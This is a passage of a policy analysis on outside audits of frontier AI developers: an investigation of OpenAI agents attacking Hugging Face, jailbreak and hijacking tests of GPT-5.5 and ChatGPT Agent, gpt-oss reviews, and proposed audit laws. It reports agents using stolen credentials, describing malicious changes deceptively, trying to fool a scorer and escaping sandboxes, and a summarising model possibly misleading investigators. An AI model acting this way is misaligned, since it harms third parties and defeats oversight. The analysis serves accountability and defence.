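GPT-5.6 Sol also described the agents' behavior too charitably. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The first write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators then had a second AI agent review the case, and it suggested that the write-up might have overstated the problem. Part of its reasoning was that other agents on the message board had approved the change, but their approval did not make the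 change any less deceptive.

Worse, GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. It had run about 5% of the agents and was now summarising the evidence against them, and it had cooperated with other agents in activity that it knew was out of bounds. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out that it had lied or deliberately misled them. They noticed no specific lie, but they were not confident that they would have caught one. They could check a passage that the model had picked out, but to find what it had left out, they would have had to read the transcripts themselves. They had given the model that job because they had no time to do it.

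Future investigators could reduce this risk by planting known incidents in the material and counting how many the model reports, or by having people read a random sample of transcripts in full. They could also use a model from another developer, which would be less likely to share the first one's biases, but the company under investigation would have to let a competitor's system read its confidential records. They would still need AI, since the investigators in this case judged that the work would have been "completely infeasible" without it in the time they had.

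### Whether another auditor could retrace the work

Financial auditors must keep working papers complete enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand what they did, what evidence they obtained and how they reached their conclusions. The papers normally stay confidential, but an inspector can open them years later and follow the reasoning.

The Hugging Face investigation meets this standard in places. The investigators published the text patterns they used to sort the messages, the errors in their estimated times, and a dated history of their drafts. An outsider with the same data could repeat much of the analysis.

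In some places the investigators could not retrace their own steps. When they wrote the report, they could no longer recall some of the searches they had run on the first visit. They described one piece of reasoning but had lost track of which agent produced it. They used a second OpenAI model to sort messages by project, but did not have a chance to check what context it had been given for each message. At least once they could not confirm a detail because they had already left OpenAI's offices, where the data was.

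Most of these gaps arose because the investigators were rushed, with only six days to work, and they deserve credit for disclosing them. But an auditor of AI agents needs to save the prompts, model version, input and output of every automated search, because the AI system is doing work that a junior colleague would otherwise do and sign for. OpenAI could have kept these records on its own premises to protect its secrets, as long as a regulator or a second auditor had the right to read them.

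### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and general terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. Nearly everything the investigators learned came from OpenAI's private records, so this right to redact covered almost the whole report.

Redactions can remove detail that readers need to judge the evidence. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, saying the rest could reveal intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The original wording matters because it is terse and often ambiguous. One agent that went on with the attack wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The quotation shows how much weight the agent gave to its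 peers' example, which a paraphrase might easily lose. The investigators put their paraphrases in curly brackets and marked the parts they were unsure of, so readers can tell which words are the agents' own.

Some redactions prevent readers from checking the investigators' numbers. The investigators first estimated that 7.5% of the agents' activity was missing because their virtual computers had been reset. They then decided that this was too high and settled on 3% to 4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons.

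The investigators state on the first page that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". As with METR's spring report, readers have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and in response the investigators corrected errors and revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They wrote that they had worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this had affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but they stood by their substantive claims.

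That admission is more troubling than the 30-passage limit, because readers can't tell whether the investigators softened a sentence. METR had made a similar admission in its Frontier Risk Report, so this was not a lapse under pressure. OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models and no other compensation, but the prospect of future access is also valuable.

### The critics and the investigators' defence

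Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible, according to Fortune (2026). He compared the investigation to a plane crash inquiry in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators get only a few days to read the records.

The comparison is partly fair. OpenAI had locked the main model away, which for the investigators was little different from destroying it. They also saw almost nothing from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the package service and, by its account, erased the earlier message board. But OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had preserved the old service's storage on 5 July, so the early messages may still exist, and an investigator with a wider remit could ask for them.

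In September, Fortune reported another episode, in which OpenAI's agents had run a message board on a German wiki. OpenAI had apparently chosen not to disclose it. The investigators might not have found this even with more freedom, since they had trouble investigating just one message board. But the questions they had agreed not to answer included whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern, which seems worth asking given Fortune's report.

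In their defence, the investigators pointed out that they had arrived while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, and that the company had shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them question nine researchers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the report, called this access to transcripts and staff "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations of such incidents. METR's July proposal had also allowed for a quick, narrow inquiry before a full one.

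The outside report gave readers an account of what happened besides OpenAI's. In its post, OpenAI described agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI discussed that motive too, but emphasized it less. The difference matters because an agent that tries to deceive its examiner is more worrying than one that looks for the answers.

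The two reports came out on the same day. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's beforehand and had no mandate to confirm its contents, which left some discrepancies unresolved. For example, OpenAI wrote that an agent had found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while the investigators mentioned two. Both may be right if the agent found two first and the rest later, but nobody was responsible for reconciling the accounts.

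Wildeford's criticism is strongest if the exercise is meant to be an investigation of OpenAI. The report contains very little about the company, and the investigators did not claim otherwise. They describe in detail what the agents did during one week and are frank about the weaknesses of their work, and their central findings rest on two separate sets of records. But people who hear "independent investigation" may wrongly assume that it also covered the company's decisions.

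### Who has checked the repairs

OpenAI's plan for preventing another such incident covers containment, monitoring, model alignment, and incident response. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will restrict network access during tests and isolate risky projects. Its systems will alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and work will pause automatically if the problem is not resolved.

An earlier repair shows why somebody should test these measures. On 5 and 6 July, after agents had caused the package service to fail, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about. It blocked the route the agents had used to gain administrator access, removed the shared credentials and rebuilt the service. It restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had found another way to reach the internet and had set up a new message board.

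Several people outside the engineering teams have examined part of the response. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review. It also brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate its key findings and help identify improvements. CrowdStrike's work may well have improved the plan, but validating an account of the attack is different from testing the repairs. A firm that helped choose the improvements is also not the ideal judge of whether they work. Wijk and colleagues could not assess the plan, although METR's July proposal had included assessing whether a developer's countermeasures would address the causes.

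METR's three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, published in October, comes closer to an outside check, since monitoring is one of the four parts of the plan. But it can't show whether the new sandboxes (the sealed-off computers in which agents work) can contain an agent that keeps trying to get out, or whether the models still look for ways out.

OpenAI found in its own test that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT service, according to CyberScoop. That is encouraging for ChatGPT's users, but the incident began in a test where OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and it will presumably need to run such tests again. Even a 100-fold reduction might not be enough at this scale. As a rough illustration, it would reduce 700 attackers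 to seven, and a single agent was enough to start the message board.

In a convincing re-test, an outsider would give many new agents impossible tasks inside the rebuilt system and keep the logs on a machine the agents could not reach. The outsider would record how many agents tried to contact one another or get out, how many succeeded, whether staff received an alert within 30 minutes, and whether the work actually stopped.

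## Whether OpenAI's fixes were checked: GPT-5.5, ChatGPT Agent and gpt-oss

In 2025 and early 2026, government testers found ways past the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.5, and outside reviewers recommended changes to the safety tests for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. OpenAI made changes in all three cases before the Hugging Face break-in, but outsiders confirmed only some of those changes.

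### A jailbreak that took six hours

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its developer has forbidden. A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it used several layers of safeguards to keep the public from using the model for hacking. It had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier sent conversations about cybersecurity to a second AI model, which blocked answers it rated too risky. OpenAI could restrict or ban suspicious accounts, and it reserved some sensitive help for vetted users.

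The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tried to bypass these safeguards. OpenAI reported in the system card that AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden answers to every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in longer tasks where the model worked as an agent.

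OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards but did not describe them. AISI could not verify that the final version worked, because the version it received had a "configuration issue". OpenAI gave no details of the issue and did not explain why it released the model before AISI could try again.

OpenAI had other evidence from separate test campaigns with outside experts. It reported that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from those campaigns. But it published only a one-sentence result and did not report whether AISI's jailbreak was among the attacks tried.

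Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. It acknowledged that the updated safeguards might be robust and that account bans gave some extra protection. That seems right, and the repair may well have worked, but the one body that had broken the safeguards and had no stake in the launch did not get to check it.

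### Later tests of a later model

The blog of AISI listed no re-test of GPT-5.5's safeguards through 26 October 2026, though the institute may have done one without announcing it.

The closest thing to a follow-up is AISI's work on the next model, GPT-5.6, released in July. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI reported jailbreaks over several rounds, and OpenAI improved the system in response. In every round, AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks, often within hours, that did not seem to reduce the model's capabilities. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

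AISI could read the monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and it could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled a message. A criminal would lack this information and would probably need longer.

A repair can stop one attack without removing the general weakness. OpenAI reports that its automated search found a universal jailbreak that let the model complete 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark despite the safeguards. After further changes, OpenAI's figure for that jailbreak fell to zero, but AISI still found others.

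OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards, but no outsider has publicly confirmed that the change stopped AISI's jailbreak. GPT-5.6 is a different model with different safeguards, so its results don't prove that the earlier fix failed, but they are a good reason not to assume that it worked.

### A one-day repair to ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, uses a browser and other tools to carry out tasks, sometimes on websites where the user is logged in. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, had early access to it and later tested the released product by attacking it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws. Under certain circumstances, they could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other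 websites.

CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws because OpenAI's other protections would stop them. It then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which takes over an agent by planting hostile instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time.

OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. A fix that fast was possible because the product runs on OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI did not mention a re-test by CAISI, but there may have been one, since CAISI already had a working attack and could have repeated it fairly easily.

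A single failed attempt would have shown little, because the attack failed half the time even before the repair. If an attack still works with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that *n* attempts in a row all fail is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

At the original 50% success rate, five attempts would all fail only about 3% of the time, so five failures would be good evidence that something had changed. But if the repair had only reduced the success rate to 5%, five attempts would all fail 77% of the time, and the tester could easily conclude that the attack no longer worked. The tester would need 59 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

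A thorough tester would also try each part of the attack separately, because fixing one flaw might stop the whole sequence but leave the other parts usable in a new attack.

The UK institute's work on the same product is much better evidence, because the arrangement included re-testing. From May 2025, AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI strengthened them in response, and AISI attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to changes in the product, OpenAI's policy enforcement and its classifier training.

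According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, a universal jailbreak was still possible, but finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got a real attacker banned. This result is more useful than "fixed" because it shows how much harder the attack had become. But OpenAI published only the overall verdict, so readers can't tell which individual reports it resolved.

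### The 22 recommendations for gpt-oss

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with them can run the model privately and train it further, so OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the larger model.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI o3, an earlier model that OpenAI rated below its "high" danger level. This result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

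Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI reported in the model card that it had acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had labelled high-urgency. Among other things, it added training data on correcting laboratory procedures, created a new troubleshooting test from unpublished procedures, and reported more clearly when a model had refused a question rather than answered it incorrectly.

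OpenAI published its reasons for declining the other three high-urgency recommendations:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for declining it |
|---|---|
| Run all the tests with software that picks the best of several attempts | It had done some of this elsewhere and expected little gain from repeating everything |
| Stop using ProtocolQA, a test of correcting laboratory procedures, to set danger thresholds | The test is imperfect, but dropping it would leave a major gap |
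| Estimate how much gpt-oss could add by answering questions that closed models refuse | Closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions, so the result would reveal little about real malicious tasks |

These answers are reasonable, and the first describes partial adoption more than refusal. OpenAI did not publish its reasons for not acting on the eight less urgent recommendations, although it did tell METR why it declined recommendations METR had made.

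In October, METR (2025) published its own account of what had happened to its recommendations.

| Recommendations | Made | Acted on, according to OpenAI | Implemented, according to METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewers | 22 | 11 | No count |
| All reviewers, high-urgency | 12 | 9 | No count |
| METR | 17 | 9 | 8, and 1 in part |
| METR, high-urgency | 6 | No count | 5, and 1 in part |

The difference between nine and eight probably comes from the recommendation that METR considered only partly implemented. METR had asked for clear criteria for rating a model "high". OpenAI listed this as done, but it had told METR only that it used a "holistic process" and, later, that it had preset internal thresholds for biological and chemical risk. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it set them.

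METR had good reason to press the point. OpenAI o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The ProtocolQA result might therefore determine whether a model counted as high, and outsiders did not know what score would have led OpenAI to stop the release.

The totals are also hard to reconcile. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and six of the 12 high-urgency ones, the other reviewers made five recommendations in total but six high-urgency ones. Perhaps two reviewers made the same recommendation and disagreed about its urgency, or OpenAI grouped the items differently from METR. A numbered list of all 22 would resolve the discrepancy.

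METR checked what OpenAI had done, which makes this the best-documented of the three cases. It relied on OpenAI's published paper and did not report repeating any experiments. METR could confirm from the paper that OpenAI added a chart, but not that the chart is correct.

OpenAI also considered only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR's nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve the post. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, because it treats drafts as confidential. METR wrote that its conclusions did not change. Still, to see what a developer changed, readers most need a comparison of before and after.

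### Released weights cannot be recalled

METR's account came out 11 weeks after the models did. By then OpenAI could do very little about any problem the account revealed. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company can't add safeguards to weights it has already released or take away anyone's access.

One repair on OpenAI's servers protected every ChatGPT Agent user. OpenAI could publish a safer version of gpt-oss, but people could keep the old one, and those who wanted to exploit its weaknesses would have the most reason to keep it. Companies that offer gpt-oss as a service can add their own filters, but these don't affect private copies.

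Reviewers of an open-weight model therefore need to settle serious findings before release and to consider what attackers could do with the weights years later, when computing may be cheaper and training methods better. OpenAI had asked METR about attackers with limited resources, but not about what would happen if, for example, a biology start-up retrained the model extensively and published the result for others to build on.

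### Why a repaired weakness can return

Developers of closed models can fix them at any time, but they also replace them every few months, and a fix may not carry over to a new model that was trained differently. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a test in which the agent resisted 67% of attempts to make it fetch and leak sensitive information. Operator, an earlier OpenAI browsing agent, had resisted 75% when it ran on o3. The test covered only the models, not the monitors around them, so the whole product may not have become less safe.

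GPT-5.6 has classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity for signs of a harmful answer. OpenAI trains them separately for each model because the patterns of activity differ, so a classifier that blocked an attack on one model can't be reused on the next without retraining.

A developer may also remove a safeguard on purpose. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to stop them from overwriting users' data. It dropped these for GPT-5.6 and relied on training instead. The score for avoiding such damage fell from 0.88 for GPT-5.5 to 0.83 for the largest GPT-5.6 model.

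The same model can reach users in several ways. OpenAI (2026) updated the GPT-5.5 system card on 24 April to describe the safeguards for customers who build the model into their own software. The results of a re-test in ChatGPT would not necessarily apply to those customers, just as limits on Grok's public account did not apply to its app.

The usual precaution is regression testing, or repeating old tests on every new version. Shortly before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it was checking that all jailbreaks from earlier testing periods remained covered. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no material regressions on "the historical jailbreaks evaluated". OpenAI did not list those jailbreaks, so readers can't tell whether they included AISI's attacks on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

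OpenAI also reported that the old cybersecurity jailbreaks did not lead to a qualifying exploit on a benchmark. This is a sensible measure of serious harm, but a jailbreak could produce no qualifying exploit and still extract some forbidden advice.

A good re-test also includes new attacks. For one set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to train Astra. OpenAI also searched for new techniques and found additional jailbreaks, which it then worked to block. Four private testing firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

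In an outside comparison by SecureBio, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6. It also answered slightly fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%.

An outsider's new test can also complicate a developer's good result. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether its models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But on 28 September AISI reported that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results may be correct, because the two tests used different tasks and the improvement OpenAI measured did not carry over to every similar situation.

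### What a remediation record needs

A remediation record tracks each finding until someone confirms the fix or the developer declines to make one. The published information on GPT-5.5, ChatGPT Agent and gpt-oss would complete only part of such a record.

| Field | GPT-5.5 | ChatGPT Agent | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Universal jailbreak for cybersecurity requests | Two flaws that could let an attacker take over a session | No clear criteria for a "high" rating |
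| Severity | No rating, but it worked on every request supplied | No rating, but the attack worked about half the time | High urgency, according to METR |
| Owner | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Deadline | Not published | Not published, though the repair took one business day | 14 business days, the limit for all recommendations |
| Version fixed | A "final configuration" with no published identifier | Not published | None, as OpenAI has not published the criteria |
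| Re-test by whom | AISI tried but could not | No re-test reported | METR, from published documents |
| Status | Changed but unconfirmed | Fixed, according to OpenAI | Partly addressed |

Both sides need to agree on a severity scale before testing starts. OpenAI said in September that it was working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks. In its tests of Astra, it considered how much forbidden help a jailbreak produced and how much the jailbreak reduced the model's abilities. The number of hours an expert needed would be worth adding, as long as any inside information the expert had is also recorded.

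The owner of a repair is the person or team at the developer that has to make it. A deadline should come with a consequence, such as delaying the release if nobody has confirmed that a severe flaw is fixed. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without AISI's confirmation of its fix, and no published rule required it to wait.

The version field should identify the safeguards and settings as well as the model. AISI's attempt failed because of a configuration problem. With a record of the intended configuration, both sides could have checked the setup before testing began.

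The status of each recommendation should show whether the developer has declined it, changed something, re-tested its own change, or had an outsider confirm the fix. "Open" and "closed" are too crude for this. When a new model comes out, every confirmed fix should go back to "needs re-testing". A developer that declines a recommendation should give a reason, as large platforms in Europe must when they reject one from an auditor.

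OpenAI has withheld details of attacks and repairs to avoid helping future attackers. The same concern can justify delaying an entry until the repair is in place, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the date of a completed repair or the name of whoever re-tested it. OpenAI already tracks findings and the status of repairs during outside testing, so it probably has most of this information.

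## New rules and proposals for audits of frontier developers

OpenAI could release GPT-5.5 before the UK's testers had confirmed its fix because no published rule required it to wait. During 2026, researchers, legislators and the White House all wrote terms for outside audits of the companies that build such models. In January, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) published a detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, as part of a project led by the nonprofit AVERI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, became law in July. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require audits nationwide. In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

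| Text | Is it binding? | Who picks and pays the auditor? | What does the public see? | Must anyone track the fixes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVERI-led proposal | No | Left open, with a call to find alternatives to payment by the company | A summary or redacted report | Not among its eight principles |
| SB 315 | Yes, with audits from 2028 | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | No |
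| FRONTIER Act | Only if Congress passes it | The developer, though the largest must pick a licensed organisation | A summary and a redacted report | Yes, for the largest developers |
| White House accord | No | The developer | The deadlines announced in December don't cover publication | The company's own staff and a board committee |

### AVERI's proposal to audit the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: misuse of a model, unintended model behavior, theft of the model or of users' data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. This scope is far wider than that of METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered only whether agents could start a rogue deployment.

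The auditor would examine the whole company because a correct test of one part can give a wrong impression of the rest. Suppose an auditor finds that a public chatbot refuses to write malware. The company may still run a version without those refusals on its internal network, where any employee can use it. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error. To avoid it, auditors would examine the company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions, as well as its models.

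The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence they can justify. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly reaches conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best that anyone was achieving in January, and they recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on the company's word and gives more weight to risks across the company. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, so the proposal includes research to make them possible.

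METR's assurance checklist illustrates why the levels matter. If a developer writes that it never penalised a model for thinking about cheating, an auditor at AAL-1 may have to accept the answer. An auditor at AAL-4 would presumably need training records that the developer could not have altered. Two reports could therefore reach the same conclusion and deserve very different amounts of trust. But the level describes the audit, not the company, so a developer with poor safeguards could still advertise an AAL-2 audit.

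Auditors would also list the assumptions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse when one of them stopped being true. For example, an auditor might conclude in March that a company's coding agents can't reach the internet, on the assumption that they have no browser. If the company gives them one in May, the conclusion lapses, even if the next full audit is ten months away. To catch such changes, Brundage and colleagues propose periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily.

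Companies would get a structured opportunity to correct factual errors before publication, but no power over the conclusions. Each report would state its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The board, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full version, while the public might get a redacted one.

None of the eight principles covers whether the company carries out the recommendations. Continuous monitoring might reveal that a flaw remained, but the company would not have to explain why. The principles also don't give users or victims a way to report harms to the auditor, although the auditor could adjust the audit's scope as new issues emerged.

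The contributors include people at METR, Apollo Research, the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. These organisations could get more work if developers adopted the proposal, so the parts that concern auditors themselves, such as accreditation and legal protection, deserve close scrutiny. Their interest is no reason to reject the proposal, and few people outside such organisations know enough about frontier audits to write one.

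### Illinois requires an audit of the company's own rules

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the third state to require frontier developers to publish safety information, after California and New York, and the first to require third-party audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). The law covers companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. The statute sets no deadline for completing the audit.

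In Illinois, unlike in New York, it will be clear which companies the law covers. From January 2027, large frontier developers must register with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of them. Anyone could compare this list with the published audits. A developer could fail to register, but its absence would be easy to notice because few companies are big enough to be covered.

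The auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed its frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists some of the required contents, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous and how it protects unreleased model weights. The framework must also address risks from models the company uses only internally, which the Digital Services Act doesn't cover.

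The weakness of this approach is that the company writes the rules it will be audited against. SB 315 lists ten topics that the framework must address but doesn't set a required level of safety. If a developer promises to test for biological weapons "where appropriate", an auditor would struggle to show that it had broken its promise. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation of its framework and up to $3 million for each later one, which gives the company a reason to promise little.

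Even so, an audit like this could have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Unlike the Midas Project, an auditor under SB 315 would have been entitled to see the materials needed to judge OpenAI's compliance, which should include its tests of the model's autonomy. The audit also covers compliance with the law's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evading control. An auditor therefore has no duty to examine harms like Grok's sexualised images, however many victims there are. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state, but the auditor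 is not required to read those reports.

### Evidence and redactions under SB 315

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. The statute doesn't mention interviews with staff or direct use of the company's systems. An auditor could argue that these are necessary too, but a company could reply that "materials" doesn't include employees.

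The company may also forbid the auditor to copy documents, take notes or remove anything from the premises. These limits protect valuable secrets, but they make it hard for auditors to keep the evidence behind their findings. The Hugging Face investigators had the same problem. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but SB 315 does not require the developer or the auditor to keep the auditor's working papers.

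The report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviation and the reasons for it, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also name the staff who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain the method. If auditors complete these parts properly, their reports will be much better on integrity than most of the 20 that Staufer and colleagues scored.

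The company must publish the report with a summary within 30 days of receiving it. The company decides what to redact, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. Unlike a European regulator, the state attorney general gets only the redacted version, even on request, and so will have trouble judging whether the redactions were necessary.

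SB 315 doesn't set out a process for the company to comment on the auditor's draft. It gives the company no right to change the conclusions, but it doesn't expressly forbid pressure on the auditor to soften them. The auditor may recommend improvements to how the company ensures compliance, but the company has no duty to respond, unlike a platform under the Digital Services Act. The following year's audit might find the same problem, and the attorney general could seek a fine if it were a violation.

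### The FRONTIER Act adds a second kind of audit

The bill's sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It was introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

The bill would divide frontier developers by size, with "large" ones being those that have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The bill would improve on that audit by letting the auditor question staff and examine systems, and by having federal regulations set minimum requirements for the company's framework.

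A "very large" developer is one that has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. It would also have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards are good enough and whether the company follows them.

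The test for "good enough" is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. One natural way to apply it is:

expected benefit > probability of catastrophe × damage

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million, and a popular model could easily be worth more than that to its users. The model would pass on this reading, although many people would consider a 1% chance of such a disaster unacceptable. The people who bear the risk may also get few of the benefits. The bill doesn't prescribe this formula or any maximum probability, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

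The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends leaving the details to licensed organisations, arguing that technical standards written into a statute would soon be out of date. That is a good argument against putting benchmarks in the law, but a weaker one against limiting the probability of disaster, because such a limit doesn't depend on current technology.

### Fixes within 30 days, at least on paper

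The FRONTIER Act is much more specific than SB 315 about what happens after a finding. A verifier might discover, for example, that a company's AI agents can edit their own logs.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time |
| Day 14 | The company tells the verifier that it will store the logs on a separate machine |
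| Day 21 | The verifier gives a signed opinion on whether this would be adequate |
| Day 30 | The company sends that opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted report |

The verifier's opinion covers actions that the company "has taken or intends to take", so a sensible plan could pass before the company has acted on it. The Under Secretary can order a further assessment of whether the company carried out the plan, but doesn't have to. Otherwise, the next outside check may come with the verifier's next regular report, up to six months later. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can wait roughly twice as long.

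Sending the report to the company and the government at once protects the verifier from pressure to soften it before the government sees it, but the company then has no guaranteed chance to correct mistakes first. METR's exchanges with Anthropic showed how useful those corrections can be. The verifier could get most of the benefit by checking individual facts with the company without sharing its draft conclusions.

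The bill includes a version of AVERI's expiring conclusions. The verifier has seven days to report new information that invalidates an earlier favourable finding, makes a recommended fix inadequate, or makes something the company told the government inaccurate. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend use of the model, even inside the company.

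Disputes over redactions would go to the Under Secretary, who could read the full report in private and rule within 30 days. METR's agreements with developers have no such procedure. Only the Under Secretary, the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could ask for a review, so a verifier that thought a company had hidden an important fact would have to persuade one of them to act.

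Companies and verifiers would both have to keep the unredacted assessment and its supporting materials for at least five years, but this rule would only preserve records that someone had made. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) objects that the bill doesn't require contemporaneous records, which are made as events happen.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an August 2026 forum post, criticises how little the bill provides for the Under Secretary's office. Three sets of regulations would be due within 180 days. The office would then have to license verifiers, read their reports and rule on redactions, all of which need staff with technical knowledge.

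The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported in June that some in the AI industry objected to the auditing and data-sharing requirements in an earlier draft of the bill. OpenAI endorsed the audit requirement in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Companies also have a reason to prefer a federal law, because it could replace several state ones. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws that the bill aims to limit. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, it might displace the Illinois audits before they began. The largest developers would then face stricter audits than Illinois had planned. But a company with $600 million in revenue that had spent only $900 million on AI over three years could escape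 the audit requirement.

### Voluntary promises in Europe and Washington

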